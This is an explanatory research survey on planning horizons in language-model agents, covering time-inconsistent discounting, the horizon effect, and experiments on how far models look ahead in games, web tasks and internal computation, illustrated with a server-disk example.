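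Wang and colleagues report that a model trained to think before acting completed 77.4 percent of a set of household tasks, against 77.8 percent for FLARE, their search method. Their propositions hold for any agent whose scores don't take the future into account. A language model that chooses one step at a time may or may not be such an agent, so experiments on that particular model are needed to find out.

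### Why the agent keeps changing its plan

The server agent first plans to delete files once and then do nothing for two steps. At the second step it abandons this plan and deletes files again, although nothing unexpected has happened.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of behaviour in people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considers someone who plans their spending over many years and cares less about a year the further away it is. If the weight they give a year depends on its distance from the present, the weights shift as time passes, and the plan that was best in January may no longer be best in June. One result, which he calls the "mañana effect", is that people keep putting off unpleasant tasks they sincerely intend to do later.

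Strotz proved that, among weights that depend on distance in time, only discounting at a constant rate avoids this. If each year counts for 90 percent of the year before, then 1958 counts for 90 percent of 1957 whether one is deciding in 1956 or in 1957. A person carrying out a plan therefore agrees with every trade-off between later dates that they made when planning.

Limited lookahead is also a way of weighting the future. An agent with a depth of three gives the next three steps a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. It is therefore indifferent to anything that happens at step four until it has moved one step forward, when step four counts as much as step three. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) calls this a constant horizon and gives an example of how badly it can turn out.

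In one example, an agent can collect a reward at any step, after which it receives nothing more, or it can wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect the reward one step later, so it never collects it. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and has no limit on how far it looks ahead waits twice, collects 3/4 and has no reason to change its plan along the way.

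The cause is a mismatch that Mirrokni and colleagues describe in games with several players. A player who looks two moves ahead must assume that the next player looks only one move ahead, because the calculation ends there. But on their turn, the next player also looks two moves ahead, and so sees one move beyond where the first calculation ended. The same mismatch arises in receding-horizon planning, where the next player is the same agent one step later.

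A fixed deadline, which Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime, removes the conflict. The agent counts every reward up to a fixed date and none after it. In their example, an agent with a deadline at step ten waits until step ten and collects 10/11. It looks one fewer step ahead each time, so no new step comes into view and changes its plan.

Suppose the server agent's deadline is the end of step eight. It would need six deletions to keep the disk from filling before then, so it migrates. If the deadline is the end of step five, it needs only three deletions, so it deletes files three times and stops. The agent keeps to this plan because the deadline is fixed, but whether the plan is good depends on the date chosen. If the company scraps the server at step five, deleting files is the best possible decision and saves 1 over migrating. If the server stays in use, the disk fills at step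 six, when the agent no longer counts the harm and can no longer migrate.

Constant discounting has the same weakness. An agent with unlimited lookahead and a discount factor of 0.5 plans on the first day to wait two steps, delete files eight times and then let the disk fill. It follows this plan exactly and incurs a total loss of 18, the same as the agent that kept changing its plan. With a factor of 0.9, it waits two steps and then migrates.

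In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) found that a simulated agent can act consistently and still lack foresight. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or earn 1,000 by holding out for six steps. They tested for inconsistency by comparing each action with what the agent had planned one step earlier. With constant discounting, they found no inconsistent actions at any discount factor they tried. But at factors of 0.4 and below, the agent took the small reward every time and collected 792 over 200 steps, while the patient policy earned 33,000. The same test would flag the depth-three server agent at its second step but miss an agent that had planned all along to let the disk fill.

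Their agent's search stopped after ten steps, so it too had a moving horizon, yet it kept to its plans. Lattimore and Hutter partly explain this by proving that cutting off a discounted future after N steps loses little if N is large enough. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound on the loss is about 2 when N is 10 and about 0.05 when N is 50. The bound shrinks because discounting has already made the steps beyond the cut almost worthless. It also measures the loss by the weights of the first plan, so it leaves out harm that falls after that plan's last step. It gives no reason to expect a small loss from an outage that matters as much next month as it does today.

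Lattimore and Hutter also remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example. They give no data for this, and Berliner had seen chess programs postpone a loss for five or six moves in a row. Both observations fit the server calculation, in which the effect appears only within a certain range of planning depths and only when the planner can delay the harm for a small penalty.

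Strotz describes two ways for people to deal with their own inconsistency. One is *consistent planning*, in which they predict what they will actually do later and choose the best present action given that. Lattimore and Hutter develop this as a game between the agent's present and future selves. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study a related game in which each time step has a separate decision maker with its own discount factor. In the growing-reward example, an agent that expects its later selves to wait at some steps and collect at others can get 2/3 instead of nothing.

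In the server case, this works only at some depths. A depth-five agent that expected to keep deleting files would count five deletions instead of three and would migrate, but a depth-three agent would count at most three and keep postponing.

The other method is *precommitment*, in which people bind themselves today to what they want to do later, for example by signing up to a savings plan. This suits someone who intends to do the unpleasant task tomorrow, but the depth-three agent never chooses a plan that includes a migration. Binding it to its first plan would lead to one deletion and a full disk at step four, for a total harm of 11. Precommitment can save the server only if someone who can see past step three schedules the migration.

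## How far ahead language models look, and whether they act on it

The server calculations assume that every harm inside the agent's plan affects its choice, but this may not hold when a language model deliberates in writing. Researchers therefore have to measure both how many steps ahead a model looks and whether what it foresees changes what it does. Chen and colleagues measured both, using the reasoning traces from their board-game experiment.

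### Depth in written reasoning

The game, four-in-a-row, has a board of four rows and nine columns, and players take turns placing a piece on any empty square. It appears online less often than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory, and psychologists had already modelled how people plan in it. Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models, with four games for every pair. They analysed 14 of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, and left out the other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they could get only summaries of those models' reasoning.

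The average depth is 1.78 plies, but models range from 1.00 to 3.48. A typical trace contains the model's own candidate moves and a few of the opponent's replies, but seldom the model's answers to those replies. People look four to six plies ahead in the same game, and experts look further than beginners, according to a 2023 study by van Opheusden and colleagues. That study inferred people's search trees by fitting a search model to their moves, while Chen and colleagues counted the moves that language models wrote down. The comparison is rough because a language model may look further ahead than it writes.

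GPT-5 extracted the trees, and missing the deeper moves could have made the models look short-sighted. Chen and colleagues checked its extractions against 140 traces that one person had annotated. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on the maximum depth in 98.6 percent of the traces, and found 158 moves at depth three or beyond, compared with the annotator's 164.

Models that searched more won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger search trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. The advantage seemed to come from considering more first moves. When Chen and colleagues controlled for this breadth, depth no longer predicted the win rate. But they compared only 14 models, and those that searched more deeply also tended to search more broadly, so depth may still help.

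Written search is also shallow in Go. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 600 life-and-death problems, where the task is to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The traces averaged 2.5 to 5.4 steps deep, depending on the model and the difficulty. This count appears to include the verdict at the end of each line of play. If so, the lines are one move shorter than the count.

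The models looked about as far ahead on hard problems as on easy ones. The main solution lines average 2.8 moves for easy problems, 6.6 for medium ones and 11.9 for hard ones. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find the move without a list of options, its traces averaged 4.8, 5.3 and 4.9 steps, while its success rate fell from 27.8 percent to 11.0 and then 4.4. Summaries of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning stayed at about four steps, while its success rate fell from 65 percent to 21 and 19. On the hard problems, these models usually stopped looking ahead well before it was clear whether the stones would live or be captured.

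A simple tree search without a neural network reached about the same depth as Kimi-K2.5 but solved only 5 percent of the easy problems and 1 percent of the rest. Bai and colleagues conclude that the stronger models succeed by finding the right first move early and concentrating their effort on it. They did not test whether the later moves in a trace affect the answer.

### Which parts of the search affect the move

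To find out whether deep moves matter, Chen and colleagues compared four formulas for predicting a model's move. All four score a board position by counting pieces near the centre and lines of two, three or four that the opponent has not blocked. They differ in which positions they score.

Suppose move A leaves a position worth 5 to the player, but the opponent's best reply cuts this to 1. Move B leaves a position worth 3, and the best reply cuts it to 2.

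| Formula | How it values a first move | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | Scores the position right after the move, for every legal move | 5 | 3 | A |
| Myopic | Does the same, but only for moves considered in the trace | 5 | 3 | A |
| Full-tree | Scores the leaves of the trace's tree and backs the scores up | 1 | 2 | B |
| Discount | Mixes both, with weight γ on the backed-up value | 5 − 4γ | 3 − γ | A if γ is below 2/3 |

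The discount formula reduces to the myopic one when γ is 0 and to the full-tree one when γ is 1. Chen and colleagues fitted the formulas to each language model separately, leaving out one model with too few usable trees. For all 13 remaining models, the myopic formula predicted the moves better than the full-tree formula. When the two predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. But van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

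The myopic formula also did better than the one without a tree, so the trees were still informative. Knowing which moves a model had considered helped to predict its choice, especially for models that considered only a few.

To check whether the fitting procedure itself favoured one formula, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from the full-tree and myopic formulas and tested whether the procedure could identify which formula had produced them. It could for 12 of the 13 models. They also repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring positions. The myopic formula again fitted better than the full-tree one for all 13 models, but this time γ was above zero for three of them: GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21) and medium effort (0.44), and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23). Chen and colleagues call these weights small, but 0.44 is a substantial share, so the result for GPT-OSS-120B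 depends partly on how one scores positions.

A myopic player can still avoid some dangers. It scores the position after its own move, and that score includes the opponent's open lines, so it can tell that it must block three in a row without simulating the reply. Models that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more games. However, a myopic player misses losses that aren't yet visible on the board.

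### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A formula can predict a model's choices well without describing how the model makes them, so Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of three of the models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph by the candidate move it belonged to and how far ahead it looked. They then deleted some of the paragraphs, gave the model its shortened trace, and made it choose a move without any further reasoning.

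Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in 0.0 to 2.1 percent of turns. The table shows the results of also deleting text about one candidate move, with one figure for each of the three models.

| Text deleted besides the final decision | Moves changed when the text concerned the chosen move (%) | Moves changed when it concerned the most-discussed rejected move (%) |
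|---|---|---|
| Everything about the candidate | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Everything except first-step paragraphs | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The reasoning clearly influenced the move, since the model often chose a different move when the discussion of its chosen move was deleted. Almost all of that influence came from paragraphs about the candidate move itself. Restoring the paragraphs about later moves lowered the rate of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points.

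The figures for the rejected move are more relevant to delayed harm. If a model had rejected a move because of a loss several plies away, deleting the text about that loss should sometimes have made the model choose the move, but this almost never happened. The test is indirect, because Chen and colleagues did not select moves that the model had rejected for a distant loss.

The experiment is also limited because removing the deeper analysis may not remove what it found. A paragraph that ends the discussion of a move with a verdict, such as that the move looks weak, counts as a first-step paragraph if it names no later moves, even though the model wrote the verdict after its deeper analysis. The fitted formulas do not have this problem, because a verdict based on deep search should have made the full-tree formula predict better. Together, the two results are good evidence that these models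 mostly ignored their own lookahead in this game.

### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. A model may be unable to carry values back through a long text because the relevant positions are scattered over thousands of words. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing outcomes. Or it may be right to ignore distant predictions, because a model that often gets the board wrong after three imagined moves would play worse if it relied on those predictions.

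The last explanation would make short-sightedness sensible in four-in-a-row, but it applies less well to the server. Predicting that a growing database will fill a disk takes only a little arithmetic and doesn't require guessing an opponent's replies. But a model that had learned a general habit of discounting distant events would ignore this forecast too.

None of these explains why the models write the deeper moves at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that writing text that doesn't affect the decision has little downside for a model, so training doesn't remove it. People, by contrast, find deliberation tiring, which gives them a reason to stop when it no longer helps.

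### Short-sightedness without the horizon effect

Suppose a language model manages the server and chooses as the myopic formula describes. It compares the server just after a deletion, when it is running with some space free, to the server just after a migration starts, when it is offline. The deletion looks better, so the model deletes files. It may then write that the disk will fill next week, but this doesn't affect its choice.

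A planner shows the horizon effect in Berliner's strict sense only if it detects a harm and that harm influences its choice, as the loss of the bishop did in his program. An agent that ignores the deep part of its search doesn't meet this condition, even if it deletes files every day and ends up with the same outage.

An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by changing the forecast in the trace so that the disk fills in thirty days instead of three. An agent with the horizon effect and a depth of three should stop deleting and wait, because the failure is already beyond its plan, while the myopic agent should go on deleting. The remedies also differ, because longer reasoning would not help the myopic agent, which would ignore the extra steps too. It needs either a better judgment of the state right after each action or a mechanism that gives weight to later states.

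### When a program does the looking ahead

A search program can supply that mechanism. Wang and colleagues tested this with an agent that answers questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and other things. Each question came with part of the graph containing at least one path to the answer, so the agent could not fail for lack of information. They kept the language model the same, by default Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only the rule for choosing the next link.

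They also identified traps among the possible first steps, using only the graph and before running any agent. A trap is a step that ranks near the top by its immediate score but makes the answer unreachable, or much further away than another available step would. They used only questions for which at least one other first step led to the answer.

| Rule for choosing a step | Fell into a trap at the first step (%) | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error (%) |
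|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search, eight paths kept | 71.9 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6 | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| FLARE, three-step tree search | 17.8 | 3.2 | 29.7 |

Beam search fell into traps more often than the simplest rule did. It ranks paths by their immediate scores, and traps score well on these, as do the decoys in the proof about beam search. Looking only two steps ahead cut the rate of falling into traps by more than half.

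Wang and colleagues then chose the first step for the agent. The best-immediate-score rule, beam search and two-step lookahead performed equally well after a correct first step, and all three failed after a trap. Wang and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, which did not include FLARE. If the result holds, most of the difference between these three rules comes from a single early choice, and looking ahead helps most before the agent commits to a path.

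With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter model often did better than the much larger GPT-4o did when choosing one step at a time. In one setup on the WebQSP question set, it answered 85.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 78.3 percent for GPT-4o. The remaining failures were mostly of another kind, such as going in circles or stopping too soon.

Because Wang and colleagues imposed these rules, the 55.6 percent does not show how often a model would fall into a trap if it could reason freely. The evidence on that question comes from Chen and colleagues, whose models were free to look ahead and wrote down some lookahead, but mostly did not use it.

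A search program that makes a language model less short-sighted can also make the horizon effect possible for the first time. FLARE looks three steps ahead and backs up what it finds to the first action, so a harm that it detects can change its choice. In the earlier calculation, the server agent went from waiting to deleting files at depth three. Whether the horizon effect occurs depends on the scoring, because FLARE has a language model compare whole imagined paths, and that model might or might not penalize a path that ends with a nearly full disk.

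### Agents with a simulator they can consult

A developer can give a model a simulator and let it decide when to look ahead, instead of running a search around the model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They tested nine models that accept images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

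The models differed widely in how often they used the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it at least once in 99.6 percent of tasks, GPT-5-mini in 61 percent, GPT-5 in 21 percent and the smallest Qwen model in 7 percent. Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models by 4 to 8 percentage points, left one unchanged, and raised GPT-5's by 1 point and GPT-5-mini's by 2. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, the average success rate fell on all four tasks.

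GPT-5's average gain was small, but its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 percent in Sokoban. In both games one wrong move can make the goal unreachable, so a preview should help most there. On the other two tasks, its success rate changed little or fell slightly. A capable model can evidently benefit somewhat from a simulator, even though it seldom calls one.

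Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the cases where simulation hurt performance. Many models kept replanning after every simulation without making progress. Others misread the result, or used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Tasks with more simulator calls also had lower success rates, although task difficulty may explain both.

In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation starts from the real current state and shows the result of one action, so even perfect use of it would not reveal harm that appears a week later. On the server, the simulation would show some free space after the deletion and an interruption after the migration starts, so an accurate one-step simulator would support deletion, the short-sighted choice.

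### Planning that never appears in the trace

A model might also look ahead inside its network, without writing anything. Its written reasoning would then understate how far ahead it looks, and an agent could respond to a distant harm that doesn't appear in its trace.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how far ahead language models look. It uses star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of the connections and the name of the node at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first node on the way there from the centre. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the whole branch internally to do better than guessing.

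A small network trained from scratch managed branches of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, also reached five, and reached seven when the prompt included worked examples. These figures are generous, because a model passes a given depth if it does detectably better than chance. Models trained instead to write out the steps solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

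Seven unwritten steps are more than the 1.78 plies in the game traces, but the two tasks differ. The star graph task gives the model its destination, and the small network appeared to work backwards from it. An agent looking for delayed harm has to work forwards from an action to consequences that nobody has specified. The result shows that unwritten computation can span several steps, but not that a model uses it to foresee an outage.

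Planning inside the network is easier to demonstrate over a few words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. For example, when Qwen-3 14B completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it represents "accountant" before it writes "an". When they switched off such representations, the model chose "an" less often where it was correct. Smaller models had weaker versions of the same mechanism.

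This planning extends only a very short way ahead. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line towards it. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does build lines towards a planned rhyme, such as "rabbit".

A network can also contain information about the future that has no effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the open models it examined encode information about upcoming text at the line break but do not rely on it when they write the next line. These models include every Qwen3 size up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama 3 size up to 70 billion. Chen and colleagues found much the same in written reasoning, where the deeper moves were present but made little difference.

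Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small separate networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in its reasoning. In one task, the model had to count how often a digit occurs and say whether the total is odd or even. Prediction accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90 percent. On easier questions, an early state sometimes gave a rough indication of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan.

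These results suggest that current models do most of their long calculations in writing, which supports using traces to study how far they look ahead. Training could change this. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to compute several steps ahead internally before it outputs a word, and reports better results on structured puzzles such as Sudoku. An agent trained this way could have a planning horizon that nobody can read from its text.

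None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence that models ignore their own lookahead comes from one board game and from models with readable reasoning traces, most of them released in 2025. Bohnet and colleagues' results with Gemini 3 Pro on block puzzles are a reason not to assume that newer systems are equally short-sighted. Repeating the deletion experiment on a proprietary model would require reading and editing its full reasoning, which for now generally only the developer can do.

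## Errors at the end of the lookahead, and why searching deeper may not remove them

A search program can base its choices on a language model's predictions and scores, but those choices are then only as good as the predictions and scores. In the server calculations, the agent predicted every step correctly and erred only in what its leaf evaluation left out. An agent that simulates the future in text can also predict the steps wrongly. Searching deeper may then reveal a loss, or it may only add more steps that the agent can get wrong.

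### Following one decision

WebDreamer, the web agent that Gu and colleagues built, samples candidate actions from a language model and drops those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining candidate, a model describes how the page would change. To simulate a second step, the model imagines an action on the predicted page and describes the result. GPT-4o rates each imagined path as complete, on track or incorrect, the same scale that Koh and colleagues used, and the agent averages the ratings over several simulations of the same candidate. It then carries out the candidate with the highest average and starts again from the real page.

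Suppose the server agent works this way and has to choose between deleting temporary files and migrating the data. The coming outage can count against deletion only if the prediction includes it and the judge gives it weight. Gu and colleagues ask the model to describe only the effects of the action. For deletion, an accurate description might be that free space rises from 5 to 12 percent. It can leave out the database's growth, because the deletion doesn't cause it.

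The model may also be too hopeful and predict that the deletion will solve the storage problem, because that is the purpose of deleting files. Even if the prediction mentions that the database is still growing, the judge may misread it. On a three-value scale, "on track" covers both a server whose disk will fill tomorrow and one whose disk will last for years.

With one simulated step, WebDreamer completed 37 percent of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26 percent for an agent that didn't look ahead. In a separate test on shopping tasks, having the judge rate candidate actions without simulation gave only a small gain. With two or three simulated steps, the agent still did better than without lookahead, but by less.

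Gu and colleagues traced this mainly to the actions the model generated while simulating each path. It tended to propose actions that would help complete the task, even when the predicted page did not offer them. Paths with different first actions therefore all looked somewhat correct, and the judge had little basis for preferring one. On the server, a path that begins with a deletion might continue with the agent adding a second disk, although the machine has no room for one, and deletion would then score as well as migration.

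Omissions also accumulate with depth. Suppose each predicted step has a 10 percent chance of dropping the database's growth from the simulation. The probability that the growth is still included is 0.9³, or 73 percent, after three steps, and only 48 percent after seven. The server agent first preferred to migrate at a depth of seven, so more than half of the simulations long enough to reveal the problem would lose the growth.

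Longer simulations may still be useful in training. In *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent practises on web pages generated by a language model. The model predicts how each action changes the page, the agent acts on the predicted page, and at the end a model judges whether the simulated session completed the task. The training also includes real recorded expert sessions to keep it stable.

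Training reportedly worked best with sequences of four to five imagined steps, whereas a single step worked best for WebDreamer. This may be because a faulty simulation is only one of many examples in training, but in WebDreamer it can determine a real action. For delayed harm, though, sequence length matters less than the reward, which depends only on whether the agent completes the task (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), as in TreeFlex's training.

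### What a model's own predictions add

Gu and colleagues ran a test without simulation and took the result as evidence that predicting the next page is what helps. But removing the simulation also removes text about each candidate, which might help for other reasons. Chen and Chen separated the two possibilities in their household game by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the note the judge read beside each candidate.

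Each decision offered four actions. Usually one was optimal, two were possible but worse, and one was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. Without notes, the judge chose correctly in 67.7 percent of decisions with Llama 8B and 85.3 percent with both Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B. The table shows how each kind of note changed accuracy, in percentage points.

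| Note beside each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler text of the same length as the simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| The model's own simulations, swapped among the candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true result, with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
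| The true result, with newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The full true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The judge chose worse when the notes were swapped or reversed, so it did use what it read. Filler text made almost no difference, so length alone had little effect. The model's own simulations therefore failed to help because they gave the judge little new information it could use.

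Whether an action would work at all mattered most. Llama 8B described 86 percent of the impossible actions as succeeding, an overly optimistic error. The larger models did so for only about a quarter, but most of their correct warnings were unnecessary because the judge already ranked the impossible action last. Qwen's simulations predicted the failure in 84 percent of those decisions and 62 percent of the others, while Gemma's did so in 80 and 62 percent.

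Predictions from a better-informed source did help. Llama 8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read Qwen's simulations. Asking a model to check first whether an action was possible helped less. This made the simulations of impossible actions more accurate but improved the choices of only one of the three models, by 1.3 points. For the server, this suggests taking the disk-use forecast from a monitoring tool or a stronger model instead of asking the same model to think again.

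The gap was widest when the best action was to look somewhere new. In those decisions, the true result raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the model's own simulation changed it by between −3 and +2 points. Writing out a guess doesn't enable a model to predict what is in a drawer it has never opened.

Simulation did help Qwen over whole games, and its own simulations worked slightly better than the true next observations (90.3 percent success compared with 88.8). Yet when the agent followed a simulation to a place where it had imagined the needed object, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. This was about twice the rate at which a first visit found the object without lookahead, so the simulations contained sensible guesses.

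Chen and Chen think restating what the agent already believes helps because the history of a game grows long, and a judge given only an action such as "go to shelf 4" must search that history to work out what the action implies. Two of their controls support this. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination, without predicting anything, produced two thirds of the improvement. Swapping the simulations among the candidate actions lowered success to 76.1 percent, below the rate without simulation, so each note had to describe the action it was attached to.

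The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from Qwen. Gemma's success rate rose from 70.9 to 76.9 percent with its own simulations, but the notes without predictions gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. Gemma also succeeded in 77.6 percent of games when it took its first choice of action with no judge, so simulation only made up for the drop caused by adding the judge.

If the explanation holds more widely, a note repeating last week's disk readings might help the server agent almost as much as a written simulation of next week. The note would take less computation and add no invented details, but it would help only if the agent had seen those readings. Chen and Chen also tested only one step of lookahead, in a game where the agent can undo most of its mistakes.

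### A judge that can see the real future

If faulty predictions were the main problem, an agent with perfect predictions should do much better. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. At each step, a model proposed three actions, and the same model, given a different prompt, judged them and picked one.

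Nguyen and colleagues showed the judge the actual result of each candidate action. They saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out the action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. For two or three steps of lookahead, the model also chose the actions that followed. In completed tasks, these previews almost never differed from what happened later.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the agent with and without a tutorial, which gave step-by-step instructions for the task. People had checked 31 percent of the tutorials for everyday desktop tasks by following them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had written the rest after searching the web. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 such tasks with limits of 15 and 50 actions.

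| What the judge saw | Without a tutorial (%) | With a tutorial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No future | 43.8 and 47.4 | 51.7 and 57.4 |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 44.7 and 46.8 | 49.4 and 57.5 |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 48.0 and 50.6 | 51.6 and 57.7 |
| Real screenshots, three steps ahead | not given | 50.5 and 58.0 |

Without a tutorial, seeing two steps ahead in real screenshots raised success by 4.2 points under the shorter limit and 3.2 under the longer one, while seeing one step ahead made little difference. With a tutorial, real screenshots made no significant difference in any setting. The same was true for a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and for 169 tasks with scientific software. Text predictions did worse than real screenshots in most settings and did not improve consistently with depth.

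The tutorials raised success more than any preview did, adding 7.9 and 10 points when the judge had no preview. Most of the gain came from giving the tutorial to the model that proposed the actions. Under the shorter limit, success was 50.2 percent when only that model had the tutorial and 45.2 percent when only the judge had it. Lookahead can select only from the proposed actions, so the server agent has to propose migration before lookahead can select it.

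Nguyen and colleagues then used Gemini to sort 2,116 failed runs by cause, all from tests in which the judge had seen real screenshots. The most common cause was that the agent misjudged whether it had finished, for example by stopping when the screen showed an incomplete task. The second most common was that the judge failed to recognise progress. It often picked an action that had already failed when another candidate would have moved the task forward. Gemini's labels may contain errors, but they fit the finding that accurate previews were not enough.

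These results seem to conflict with Chen and Chen's, where the true next observation helped every model, but the settings differ. The household game reports results in short sentences, such as "Nothing happens", while a screenshot needs interpreting. Chen and Chen included an impossible action in every decision, which a preview could easily reveal. Their agents also had no tutorial. Without one, the computer-use agents benefited from real previews too, though less.

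Both results depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested only Qwen models with no special training in comparing futures, and a larger or specially trained judge might use the same screenshots better. Delayed harm would require more of the judge than these tasks did. The last screenshot shows whether a document has the right title, but it may show that a disk will fill next week only through a small number in a corner, or not at all. The judge has to notice that number and work out what will happen after the last screenshot.

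### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

The previews did no clear harm, but in some games searching deeper leads to worse decisions, even when the program can compute exactly which positions its moves lead to. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. Small errors are spread over all the leaves, and a deeper search combines more of them, whereas the horizon effect depends on one particular loss that a deeper search could reach.

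Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated it in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and keeps one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. A natural leaf evaluation is to count the 1s on the remaining board, since more 1s make a win more likely for the player who moves last.

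Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly between a winning and a losing move. With 14 moves to go, it would choose correctly 60 percent of the time if it searched one move deep, but only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, if it searched twelve moves deep. The deeper searches chose worse even though their scores were better, since the count of 1s becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. At a depth of thirteen, the program could work out the result and always chose correctly.

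Searching deeper may not remove these errors because backup repeatedly takes the highest or lowest of several uncertain scores, and so tends to select scores that are extreme by mistake. Looking one move deeper improves the scores but adds another round of selection. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), written in the 1980s, reports that Pearl showed the evaluation has to become more than 50 percent more accurate with each level to make up for this.

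Nau then changed only how the board was filled. In the new version, every move has a value of plus or minus one, and a final square wins if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar prospects. With the same evaluation and 14 moves to go, the chance of a correct decision rose from 88 percent at depth one to 98 percent at depth twelve. When neighbouring positions are alike, most leaves below a good move are good, and a few wrong scores matter less. Nau suggested that this is one reason deeper search helps in chess.

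Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, later found that pathology also occurs in some situations in real games, including two chess endgames and kalah, but did not find it to be widespread. They identified three conditions that make it worse: many possible moves at each position, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct scores.

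### Recognising a decided game

Abramson pursued another of Pearl's ideas. Most games contain positions in the middle of the tree where the outcome is already certain, such as an early checkmate. A program that recognises these positions can score them exactly instead of estimating. In Pearl's game every line ends at the same depth, so a program that only counts 1s never gets an exact score before the end.

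But some boards in this game are already decided. If a row contains only 1s, for example, the player who cuts horizontally can always keep that row and win. A column of 0s likewise guarantees a win for the opponent. Abramson wrote a second evaluation that gave such boards an extreme score and otherwise counted 1s as before.

For each search depth, he ran 100 random games between a player who searched ahead and one who saw only the next move, both using the same evaluation. The new evaluation eliminated the pathology in the settings where deeper search had hurt the player who counted 1s. It also helped where there had been no pathology. In 12-move games, a player who could see ten moves ahead won 66 of 100 games by counting 1s and 90 with the new evaluation.

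Abramson also developed a simplified model to explain why missing these positions does more damage at greater depth. In the model, an evaluation has some probability of overlooking a decided board, and backup passes the mistake up through the two players' alternating choices. The modeled probability that the mistake affects the first move grows quickly with depth.

Abramson's evaluation recognised only a few obvious patterns and was a rough count everywhere else. A judge for a language agent might likewise need to recognise only some of the states from which harm has become unavoidable. The comparison is optimistic, because Abramson's patterns were certain and easy to check, while the point at which an outage becomes unavoidable is often uncertain and hard to check.

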